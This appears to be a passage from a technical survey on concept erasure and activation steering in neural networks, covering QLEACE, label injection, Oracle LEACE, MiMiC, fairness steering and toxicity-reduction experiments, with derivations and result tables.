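Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic or edited ones. They motivate the bias with a Taylor expansion of the loss around the average input μ. For a single pixel x and a loss L, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 · E[(x − μ)³] + …

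With many pixels, the expansion also contains products of different pixels. Each term is a moment times a derivative of the loss, divided by a factorial. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the derivatives are well behaved at the start of training, the factorials make the higher-order terms very small. Training changes the derivatives, and Belrose and colleagues expect the terms to become important roughly in order. This argument makes the bias plausible but does not prove it, because it assumes how the derivatives grow.

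A network that uses only means and covariances should be fooled by an edit that changes nothing else. Belrose and colleagues therefore gave the images of one class the mean and covariance of another, a procedure they call grafting. They used the Gaussian optimal transport map. From a class with mean μ_P and covariance Σ_P to one with mean μ_Q and covariance Σ_Q, it is

T(x) = M(x − μ_P) + μ_Q, with M = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2).

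For a single pixel, M is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

The researchers trained two modern image classifiers, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, for 65,536 steps and measured how often each assigned grafted images to the target class. A network that ignored the graft would choose the target class far less than 10% of the time, the chance rate, because it would still recognise the original class. Early in training, every network was well above 10% on CIFAR-10, and ConvNeXt peaked at over 40% after about 1,000 steps. A simpler graft, which changes each pixel's distribution separately and so mainly affects the means, worked between roughly step 16 and step 4,096. Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to the grafts, and the rate at which they chose the target class often fell below chance.

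Belrose and colleagues also tested the networks on synthetic images that matched the real classes only in their low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariances. The synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes to a person, but the synthetic handwritten digits are clearly recognisable. The networks lost little of their early accuracy on the digits, probably because means and covariances describe such simple images well.

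The same pattern appears in text, where the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs correspond to first and second moments. Language models first got better at predicting sequences generated from these frequencies, then got worse. Many later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same bias. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found that for about the first 1,000 training steps, a diffusion model removed noise equally well from CIFAR-10 images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. They also prove that in a simplified model with d input coordinates, learning from covariances takes a number of examples roughly proportional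 to d, while learning from fourth-order statistics alone takes at least on the order of d³. If the covariance and fourth-order structure lie in related directions, learning the fourth-order structure also takes only about d examples, because the covariance guides the model towards it.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) equalised pairwise statistics before training, so their experiment is the closest to moment erasure. They decompose an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If shifting the images does not change their statistics, as is roughly true of textures, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. A network trained to distinguish cotton from lace at first did equally well when the researchers swapped the phases of the two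 classes, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later in training, its performance on the swapped images fell.

The researchers then gave the lace images the amplitudes of the cotton images, so that only the phases could separate the classes. The network still learned the task, and much faster than when they set every amplitude in both classes to 1, although the amplitudes contained no information about the class in either case. Natural images have strong low-frequency waves and weak high-frequency ones, and this uneven spectrum appears to direct the network towards the phases that matter. The same comparison gave similar results for a deeper network on ImageNet photographs.

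Ricci and colleagues prove that a single neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to learn from the phases of N-pixel images when the amplitude spectrum is flat, but they conjecture that little more than N examples are enough when it is uneven. How much equalising covariances slows learning may therefore depend on which covariance the classes share. An editor that gives every class a typical natural-image covariance keeps the uneven spectrum that speeds up learning from higher-order statistics.

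It is less certain that networks prefer low-order statistics as such. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training, suggests that networks may instead learn the most frequent patterns first, which in natural data are often patterns that low-order statistics describe well. On either account, networks eventually learn more than low-order statistics. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that telling cats from dogs requires correlations among more than two pixels, and that deep networks find them.

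### QLEACE: a separate map for each class

Quirke and Belrose asked how well networks learn when the low-order statistics contain no information about the class. They used LEACE to equalise the means, and derived QLEACE to equalise the covariances as well. QLEACE gives each class its own optimal transport map to a shared mean and covariance.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of each class.
2. Set the shared mean to the average of the class means, weighted by the class frequencies p_k.
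3. Find the shared covariance S that lets the classes move as little as possible. It solves S = Σ_k p_k (S^(1/2) Σ_k S^(1/2))^(1/2), where Σ_k inside the brackets is the covariance of class k. A program finds S by repeated substitution.
4. Move every image with the Gaussian optimal transport map from its own class to the shared mean and covariance.

No other way of giving the classes exactly equal means and covariances has a smaller mean squared change. The proof uses a known lower bound, which says that turning one distribution into another takes at least as large a mean squared change as turning one Gaussian into another, where each Gaussian has the mean and covariance of the corresponding distribution. The affine maps in step 4 reach this bound for distributions of any shape.

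For a single pixel, the shared standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose the pixel is 0 (black) or 1 (white) with equal probability in class A, and 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in class B. Both classes have a mean of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.354. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation is 0.427. QLEACE moves the values in class A to 0.073 and 0.927, and those in class B to −0.104, 0.5 and 1.104. The degree-N theorem implies that no quadratic classifier can now achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction.

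### Two approximate versions

The map in step 4 depends on the image's class. Quirke and Belrose also derived ALF-QLEACE, an approximate label-free version that applies the same transformation to every image and needs labels only for fitting.

1. Apply LEACE, which equalises the class means.
2. For each class, subtract the average class covariance from the covariance of that class.
3. Across all the classes, find the direction in which this difference is largest, and project it out of every image.
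4. Recompute the covariances and repeat as often as desired.

Each repetition deletes one dimension. Deleting all of them would make the covariances equal by making every image identical, so the developer has to stop earlier and accept that the covariances still differ somewhat. In one example from Quirke and Belrose, the edit deletes 15 dimensions from a photograph of a ship.

The gradient-based version uses an optimiser to adjust the pixels of the whole training set directly. It minimises a weighted sum of the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean, the squared differences between the class covariances and the overall covariance, and the squared distance from the original images. A constraint keeps every pixel within its valid range. The edited images remain easy to recognise, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make images harder to recognise. But the method only edits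 a given dataset and doesn't produce a map that a developer could apply to new images.

### Description length as a measure of learning speed

Quirke and Belrose also measured each network's prequential minimum description length (MDL), following *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), because the final loss does not show how many examples a network needed to learn. MDL is based on a scenario in which Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

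1. Alice sends the labels of a first block of images without using a model. With ten classes, each label costs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.
2. Both train the same network on this block, with the same random seed, so they obtain identical models.
3. Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the labels of the next block. A label to which the model assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.
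4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has every label.

The total number of bits is the description length. It corresponds to the area under a learning curve that plots loss on new examples against training set size. Suppose a network's labels take 3 bits each to encode for the first 10,000 images and 1 bit each for the next 40,000, for a total of 70,000 bits. If, after an edit, the network needs 30,000 images to reach 1 bit per label, the total rises to 110,000 bits, even though the final loss is the same.

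The measure also reflects how much a network had to learn. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) interprets the gap between this total and the code length of the labels under the final model as the information about the data contained in the trained weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the idea rigorous by proving that this gap, called the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

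### Results by architecture

Quirke and Belrose found that LEACE raised the description length and the final loss in every kind of network they used and on all three datasets: CIFAR-10, the larger photographs of CIFARNet, and street-view house numbers. The effect varied little with network width or depth. Widening a network beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce its description length, so extra capacity did not make up for the lost signal.

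QLEACE usually slowed learning in plain feedforward networks more than LEACE did. In ConvNeXt and Swin, it initially slowed learning more than any other edit, but after about 16 epochs (passes through the data) the loss dropped sharply and ended below that of the same networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring.

The table gives description lengths for CIFAR-10 with every pixel and colour channel scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. An MLP is a plain multilayer network, and LeNet is a small, early convolutional network.

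| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 11.41 ± 0.00 |
| LeNet | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 8.68 ± 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 1.67 ± 0.20 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 ± 0.03 | 9.00 ± 0.13 | 8.67 ± 1.20 | 9.29 ± 0.06 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

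These figures must be description lengths, although the paper's caption calls them increases in description length. An increase over unedited images would be zero in the unedited column. On this reading, QLEACE raised the MLP's description length by 60% and cut ConvNeXt's by 67%. LEACE raised the MLP's by 19% and ConvNeXt's by 2%, which is within the margin of error.

Swin's results on CIFAR-10 show why the final loss and the description length can lead to different conclusions. The edit backfired here too, but the loss stayed high for so long that the total description length was still 11% above the unedited figure. ConvNeXt's loss dropped at a similarly late stage, yet its total was the lowest in the table.

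QLEACE can backfire even with simple architectures, as it did on CIFARNet in all the MLPs with two or three layers. Whether it backfires therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network, and a developer can't assume that a simple classifier will be unable to use the information QLEACE leaves behind.

### How an edit can add information about the label

Quirke and Belrose attribute backfiring to label injection, in which an edit that depends on the label adds new information about that label to the data. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all the images lie inside a cube with one dimension per pixel and colour channel. QLEACE stretches, skews and shifts this cube differently for each class, producing slanted boxes with different shapes. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise which box an image came from.

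In the single-pixel example, QLEACE removes everything that a quadratic reader could use but makes the task easier for a stronger one. Before the edit, the values 0 and 1 occurred in both classes, so the best possible reader was right 75% of the time. After the edit, the classes share no values, so a reader can be right every time. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the edited classes match those in the first section's example with equal third moments, so a polynomial of degree 4 separates them perfectly.

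A low loss after backfiring therefore does not mean that the network has become better at recognising ships. The loss falls so far only if the validation images carry the same traces. A new photograph wouldn't carry them, since nobody can apply the right map without already knowing the class.

Some edits inject labels on purpose. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, wanted to let people publish images that others could not usefully train on. They blurred the images of each class with a different random filter, so that a network would learn to recognise the filters instead of the objects. A network trained on the filtered CIFAR-10 images classified 18.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.7% after training on ordinary images. Like QLEACE, this blurring multiplies each image by a matrix that depends on its class. Unlike QLEACE, it doesn't equalise the covariances,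 so the label information it adds may be easier to learn.

A later paper on removing this protection, *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (2023), proposes that networks would learn more about the real objects if the matrices varied more within each class or were more alike across classes. In the extreme case, as with LEACE and ALF-QLEACE, every class has the same matrix, so the matrix carries no information about the label.

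The late drop in loss is also relevant to why networks prefer simple statistics. QLEACE leaves a trace in every training image, so a network that learned the most frequent patterns first might find it early. ConvNeXt and Swin took about 16 epochs to find it, which fits better with a preference for low-order statistics. The trace could also be hard to learn for other reasons, such as its small size in any one pixel.

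### The warning about Oracle LEACE

Equalising only the means can inject labels too. Oracle LEACE, which *LEACE* introduced in an appendix, is a version of LEACE that uses the label of each input. It computes

x′ = x + Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (E[Z] − z),

where z is the input's label written as class indicators, Σ_XZ contains their covariances with the representation, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of their own covariance matrix. The formula subtracts what a linear regression on the label predicts for x, then restores the overall mean. With two equally common classes whose means differ by δ, it moves one class by +δ/2 and the other by −δ/2.

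Oracle LEACE can make a smaller edit because it uses each example's label. In the two-dimensional example in the section on LEACE, with class means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the mean squared change falls from 2.5 to 1.25. But using the label can also make the class easier to predict. If a single pixel is white (1) in 60% of class A and 40% of class B, and black (0) otherwise, Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 in class A and adds 0.1 in class B. Class A then has the values −0.1 and 0.9, and class B has 0.1 and 1.1. The classes now have the same mean and variance, but they share no values, so the best classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 100%.

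EleutherAI warned against training deep networks on the method's output when it published the method. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group suspects that the method is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, whose later layers can't adapt to the remaining traces of the concept.

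Freezing a model does not keep a concept hidden if someone can train a new classifier on the model's edited activations. In the chest X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, the embeddings came from a fixed encoder, but subtracting the fitted effect of each patient's tube label made a neural network better at detecting the tube. Oracle LEACE is therefore suited to studying how a fixed model uses a concept, but not to releasing embeddings that should hide it.

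### What the label-free versions fix

LEACE and ALF-QLEACE cannot inject labels, because both apply the same function to every input regardless of its label. By the data processing inequality from information theory, such a function cannot increase the information that an input contains about its label. It can still make existing information easier to use, so these edits do not always slow learning.

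In most of Quirke and Belrose's experiments, ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it begins with LEACE and then removes more. They suggest that deleting directions with very high variance partly normalises the data, which helps training. To test this, they normalised the images first, and the results were ambiguous. In the table, ALF-QLEACE slowed the MLP and LeNet slightly more than LEACE did, which fits their explanation. But it did not slow ConvNeXt, whose description length was slightly lower than on unedited images. For Swin, the uncertainty is too large to tell.

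The gradient-based version caused no backfiring, but it has no such guarantee. Its optimiser needs the labels to compute the class means and covariances, so the change to each image depends on the image's class. Keeping the pixels within their valid range removes the most obvious trace of the class, the differently shaped boxes, but other traces could remain. The edit also slowed the MLP's learning less than QLEACE did, and Quirke and Belrose suspect that some quadratic information remained accessible.

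They conclude that LEACE reliably makes a feature harder to learn, and they advise caution with all the quadratic methods. However, the networks still learned to classify the images after LEACE, though more slowly and with a higher final loss. A developer who wants a network never to learn an attribute would therefore need to do more than equalise the class means of its training images.

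## MiMiC: matching means and covariances to reduce bias and toxic text

Concept erasure is a poor way to stop a language model from writing toxic text. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might even write more toxic text. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) therefore edit the vectors of a source class, such as toxic text, so that their statistics match those of a target class, such as non-toxic text. They leave the target class unchanged. Editing a model's activations in this way while it runs is called activation steering. The model's weights stay the same, and it continues to generate text from the edited vectors.

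A steering method can fail even if no probe can find the concept, because success depends on the model's output. A classifier should treat two groups alike, and a language model should write acceptable text.

### The smallest edits

Let the source vectors X have mean μ_S and covariance Σ_S, and the target vectors have mean μ_T and covariance Σ_T. Singh and colleagues look for the affine function f that gives f(X) the target mean and covariance while minimizing the mean squared change, E‖f(X) − X‖².

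If only the means have to match, the edit with the smallest mean squared change adds the difference of means, μ_T − μ_S, to every source vector. Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument also covers nonlinear edits. By Jensen's inequality, the average squared length of the changes is at least the squared length of the average change. The average change has to be μ_T − μ_S, so no edit can have a mean squared change below ‖μ_T − μ_S‖², and adding the same vector every time achieves this minimum. Researchers had already been steering models with such vectors, and this result gave the practice a justification.

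Matching the covariances as well takes four steps.

1. Write the edit as f(x) = W(x − μ_S) + μ_T. The edited vectors have covariance WΣ_SWᵀ, which must equal Σ_T.
2. Expand the mean squared change. It equals ‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + trace(Σ_S) + trace(Σ_T) − 2·trace(WΣ_S). Only the last term depends on W, so the best edit makes trace(WΣ_S) as large as possible.
3. List the candidates. Every matrix that gives the right covariance has the form W = Σ_T^(1/2) R Σ_S^(−1/2), where R is a rotation or a reflection.
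4. Choose R. The trace is largest when W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, a condition that only one choice of R meets.

The resulting edit is the Gaussian optimal transport map. Belrose, Pope and colleagues used the same formula to give one image class the statistics of another. Singh and colleagues call the method MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". Like QLEACE, it treats each class differently, so label injection is possible if someone trains a new network on its output.

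### One dimension

Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Difference-of-means steering maps x to x + 3, with a mean squared change of 9. MiMiC maps x to 2x + 3, with a mean squared change of 10. A source point at 1, one standard deviation above the source mean, moves to 4 under difference-of-means steering and to 5 under MiMiC, which is one standard deviation above the target mean.

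If both classes are Gaussian, MiMiC makes their distributions identical. Difference-of-means steering matches only their means. In the earlier example of two groups of loan applicants, the groups still have standard deviations of 1 and 2 after this steering, so a classifier that uses the distance from their shared mean of 3 identifies the group correctly about 66% of the time.

The map 3 − 2x also has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so Singh and colleagues are not quite right that the two constraints alone determine the map. The requirement of a small change rules out 3 − 2x, because its mean squared change is 18.

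### Bias by neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg found that stereotyped words still clustered together after debiasing. Singh and colleagues turn this into a quantity called expected bias by neighbours. It compares the average squared distance between two source vectors with the average squared distance between a source vector and a target vector. For independent draws, these are

- 2·trace(Σ_S) within the source class, and
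- trace(Σ_S) + trace(Σ_T) + ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² between the classes.

In the one-dimensional example, the two distances are 2 and 14 before the edit, 2 and 5 after matching the means, and 8 and 8 after MiMiC. Matching means and covariances makes the two distances equal for distributions of any shape.

But equal average distances don't guarantee mixed neighbourhoods. In the first section's example with equal third moments, one class takes the values ±1 and the other takes −√2, 0 and √2. The average squared distance is 2 both within and between the classes, but in a large sample every point's nearest neighbours are identical points from its own class.

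Singh and colleagues therefore also took short biographies encoded by language models and counted how many of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label. After MiMiC, about 52% did. Singh and colleagues treat this as the chance level because 52% of the biographies are of men, although two random biographies would share a gender only 50.1% of the time. Matching the means alone left more neighbours with the same gender.

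### Predicting occupations

The biographies come from a dataset with 28 professions. Singh and colleagues encoded them with three language models, moved the men's vectors onto the women's, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting vectors to predict each person's profession. To choose which vectors to move, they used a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy.

The table gives the root mean square, over all professions, of the gap in true-positive rates between women and men, then the classifier's accuracy.

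| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 0.799 | 0.168 / 0.676 | 0.143 / 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 0.797 | 0.093 / 0.670 | 0.133 / 0.795 |
| Means | 0.141 / 0.797 | 0.094 / 0.670 | 0.139 / 0.797 |
| Means and covariances | 0.093 / 0.785 | 0.070 / 0.660 | 0.085 / 0.783 |

On BERT and Llama 2, matching the means barely changed the gap, while matching the covariances as well cut it by about 40%. On GPT-2, matching the means produced most of the reduction. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points.

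Covariances can matter even for this linear reader because, as with LEACE, equal overall means don't ensure equal treatment within a profession. Matching covariances probably helps because much of the covariance among men, and among women, comes from differences between professions. Matching it therefore also makes the professions' averages for men and women more alike.

### Conditions for equal true-positive rates

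Matching overall means and covariances can still leave a large gap in true positive rates between women and men. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are nurses, and a score for predicting whether someone is a nurse is Gaussian within each combination of gender and occupation. Among women, nurses average 1 and others −1, both with variance 1. Among men, nurses average 0.5 and others −0.5, both with variance 1.75. Women and men have the same overall mean of 0 and variance of 2, so MiMiC changes nothing. Yet classifying everyone with a score above 0 as a nurse correctly identifies 84% of the female nurses and only 65% of the male nurses.

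Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, instead ask which distributions make the gap zero. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier has equal true-positive rates in both groups, whatever costs the developer assigns to different mistakes. The classifier may use a different threshold for each group. For a single Gaussian score with two labels, a distribution is ideal exactly when the two groups agree on three quantities:

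- the difference between the two labels' means, divided by the standard deviation for the positive label,
- the ratio of the two labels' standard deviations,
- the proportions of the two labels.

The groups' means and variances can therefore differ. For example, nurses might average 2 and others 0 among women, with a standard deviation of 1, while nurses average 9 and others 5 among men, with a standard deviation of 2. Nurses then average two standard deviations above the others in both groups. With a threshold of 1 for women and 7 for men, 84% of the nurses in each group are above their threshold.

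Their method searches for the ideal distribution closest to the data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while changing only the disadvantaged group. An affine map then gives that group the required moments. On the same Llama 2 vectors of biographies, the method reduced the gender gap in every profession. It did better than both MiMiC and LEACE in many professions, and all the methods had an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.79. The guarantee assumes Gaussian classes and the best possible classifier, but the experiment used logistic regression and may not meet either condition.

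### Dialect and sentiment

Matching covariances added nothing in Singh and colleagues' second bias experiment, where the task was again to predict the sentiment of tweets in African-American or Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive from 50% to 95%, while keeping dialect and sentiment balanced overall. They then moved the Standard American English vectors onto the African-American English ones.

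| Positive tweets in African-American English | Gap: no edit | Gap: means | Gap: means and covariances | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: means | Accuracy: means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

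These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives somewhat lower accuracies. Averaged over all ten settings, the gap fell from 0.116 to 0.034 when only means were matched and to 0.042 when covariances were matched too. Adding covariances may not have helped because a binary classifier depends on a single score, and dialect may mainly have shifted that score up or down.

The edit reduces accuracy more when dialect and sentiment are more strongly associated, for the reason that He and colleagues gave for LEACE. In the most skewed data, 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive, compared with 5% in the other, so the difference between the dialects' means is mostly a difference in sentiment. Some of the lost accuracy was undesirable. Accuracy before the edit rises with the skew, which suggests that the classifier was using dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment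 and that the test tweets had the same skew.

Later work on bias still uses steering, but often tunes the strength instead of matching a moment. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares a model's activations on an input with those on a counterfactual version in which the sensitive attribute is different. It scales the difference to length one, which discards its original size, then tries a range of strengths and picks one by weighing bias against accuracy. The chosen strength therefore need not match any moment of the activations.

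In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering with a tuned strength reduced six language models' preference for Standard American English by 7% to 21% and did better than a fine-tuning baseline on every measure of bias. *DSO* (2025) learns how far to scale and shift each activation by directly optimising the fairness of the output, instead of imitating the activations of a target class.

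### Toxic text from GPT-2

For text generation, Singh and colleagues fitted both edits on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, using GPT-2 large's final hidden vector at the last token of each comment. They then applied each edit at every generation step. The model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, by up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scored the results.

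In the table, toxicity probability is the share of continuations that the classifier rated as more likely toxic than not. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. For the continuations, it is computed with GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The last column gives the edited model's own perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which shows how much the edit affects ordinary text. A gated edit changes only the vectors that are closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

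| Edit | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Means, gated | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Means and covariances, gated | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means, every vector | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances, every vector | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Matching the covariances helped but made the text somewhat less fluent. Further training on non-toxic text also gave a toxicity probability of 0.09. The best older method in the comparison reached 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2, but it uses additional trained language models at every step.

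GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for comparing matching means alone with matching both means and covariances, because the model, data and gate are the same.

### What can undo a match during generation

The theorems describe the vectors used for fitting. During generation, the edited vectors might not match the target for at least four reasons.

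Singh and colleagues fitted their statistics on the last tokens of complete comments but also applied the edit in the middle of sentences. They suggest this mismatch in token position as a possible reason why other methods did better, but they did not test it separately.

A mismatch can also develop during generation, because each chosen token becomes part of the next step's input and steered text gradually moves away from the comments used for fitting. In the GPT-2 experiment, the edit could influence later steps only through the chosen tokens, because only the output layer uses the final hidden vector. The toxicity scores include any effect of this drift over 20 tokens, but no experiment isolated it or measured it over longer texts.

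Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the edited vectors, so they can distort a match made in an earlier layer. MiMiC's experiments could not detect this distortion because they edited only the last layer. Researchers have tested for it in work on steering several layers at once.

Nobody knows the true class of a half-written sentence, so the method needs a gate that predicts which vectors to move. Singh and colleagues tested whether the gate is needed by removing it.

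### Deciding which vectors to move

In the one-dimensional example, applying MiMiC's map, 2x + 3, without a gate moves the target class from mean 3 and standard deviation 2 to mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Adding 3 instead moves the mean to 6 and leaves the standard deviation at 2. This fits the results on Wikipedia text, where the ungated covariance edit more than doubled perplexity and the ungated mean edit raised it by only one point.

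The ungated mean edit adds the same vector to GPT-2's final hidden vector at every step. GPT-2 computes each token's score as a weighted sum of that hidden vector's coordinates, so the edit raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount. It can make a swear word less likely, but it changes the word's score by the same amount however the sentence began.

With an imperfect gate, the match is no longer exact. In the example, the gate moves every point below 1.5, the midpoint between the two means. If both classes are Gaussian, it misses 7% of the source and wrongly moves 23% of the target. After the gated edit, the source mean is 2.67 and the target mean is 3.76, so more than a third of the original difference of 3 remains.

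*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) learns the gate together with the edit. A logistic regression at each layer sets the edit's strength for each activation. When the loss measured only how well the edited source matched the target, the learned strength was close to 1 for every input, because the loss did not penalize unnecessary edits. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations of target examples.

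A single affine map can also work without a gate if the size of each shift depends on the vector itself. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) first relate steering to LEACE. A common way to remove a concept by steering is to delete the component along the difference of means, replacing x with x − (s·x)s, where s is the unit vector in that direction. They prove that this equals LEACE when the vectors have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. On other data, this deletion can change the vectors more than necessary, as in the earlier two-dimensional LEACE example.

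MidSteer replaces one concept with another instead of deleting it. Let a be the covariance of the representation with the source concept's label, and b its covariance with the target concept's label. Among affine maps that change the first covariance from a to b, the one that moves the vectors least is

f(x) = x + (b − a) · [aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the data. The fraction is a linear score for the source concept, so the map moves a vector further the more strongly it expresses that concept. With b = 0, the formula becomes LEACE. Unlike MiMiC, MidSteer does not try to match the covariances of the two classes, so a quadratic reader might still distinguish them.

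Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with a simpler switch that reflects each vector, replacing x with x − 2(s·x)s. On the image generator SDXL, both methods turned horses into motorcycles, but the reflection also turned motorcycles into horses. When prompts asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image showed one fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with the reflection and stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

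The results on harmful content depend on a strength setting that multiplies the shift. Strength 1 satisfies the theorem, but the main comparison used strengths 3 and 5. At strength 5, MidSteer reduced the average toxicity of Llama 2's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing measured helpfulness. The reflection at the same strength left toxicity at 0.380 and severely damaged text on unrelated subjects. On SDXL, replacing violence with peace reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 with MidSteer and to 20.8 with the reflection. However, MidSteer changed the images slightly more overall.

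The target's covariance can also limit the strength of each edit. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adds a multiple of the difference of means at each token, choosing the largest multiple that keeps the result plausible for the target class.

1. Reduce the activations to fewer dimensions with PCA.
2. Measure the distance from the target mean, scaled by the target's covariance (the Mahalanobis distance).
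3. Find the distance that contains 95% of the target examples.
4. Add the difference of means until the vector reaches that distance. If the vector can't get that close, stop at its nearest approach.

This constrains each vector separately but doesn't match the distributions. In the one-dimensional example with a Gaussian target, the limit is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so every point ends up at 6.92. Each edited vector is barely plausible as a member of the target class, and together they have the wrong mean and no variance. Vogels and colleagues report that the generated text stays coherent, so fluency may depend more on each vector being plausible than on matching moments.

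### Steering several layers at once

Errors can build up when a developer fits an edit for each layer separately. Suppose two successive layers pass a number on unchanged, and at both layers the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 3. The edit fitted at each layer then adds 3. The first edit already matches the means, so the second moves the source mean to 6.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of steering methods based on optimal transport. The linear version, Lin-AcT, rescales and shifts each activation separately. It fits the layers in order and recomputes the activations after each edit, as concept scrubbing does with LEACE.

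Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) fit all the layers jointly in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. Their method is called LinEAS, and the work appeared at NeurIPS under that title.

1. Give every activation its own scale and shift, so that z becomes ωz + b.
2. Run source sentences through the edited model and target sentences through the original.
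3. At each layer, sort the values of each activation in both sets and add up the squared differences between values of the same rank.
4. Sum these over all layers, and adjust every scale and shift by gradient descent to reduce the total.

For a Gaussian activation, the average squared difference in step 3 approaches the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, which is 9 + 1 = 10 in the one-dimensional example. The loss ignores correlations between activations, which MiMiC matches, but LinEAS accounts for how an edit at one layer affects the next.

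The experiments used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for fitting. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses to prompts designed to provoke them, then accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 / 61.0 | 13.4 / 53.0 | 18.6 / 48.3 | 25.2 / 74.3 |
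| Difference of means, middle layer | 23.3 / 60.5 | 14.0 / 51.5 | 19.1 / 44.8 | 22.3 / 73.5 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 5.8 / 37.7 | 2.4 / 26.9 | 0.3 / 23.1 | 9.3 / 48.6 |
| Lin-AcT | 13.9 / 60.1 | 7.8 / 52.4 | 11.1 / 47.7 | 16.0 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS | 12.7 / 60.0 | 4.0 / 52.2 | 12.1 / 48.1 | 15.4 / 73.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.9 / 60.8 | 3.5 / 52.6 | 5.1 / 47.8 | 6.6 / 74.1 |

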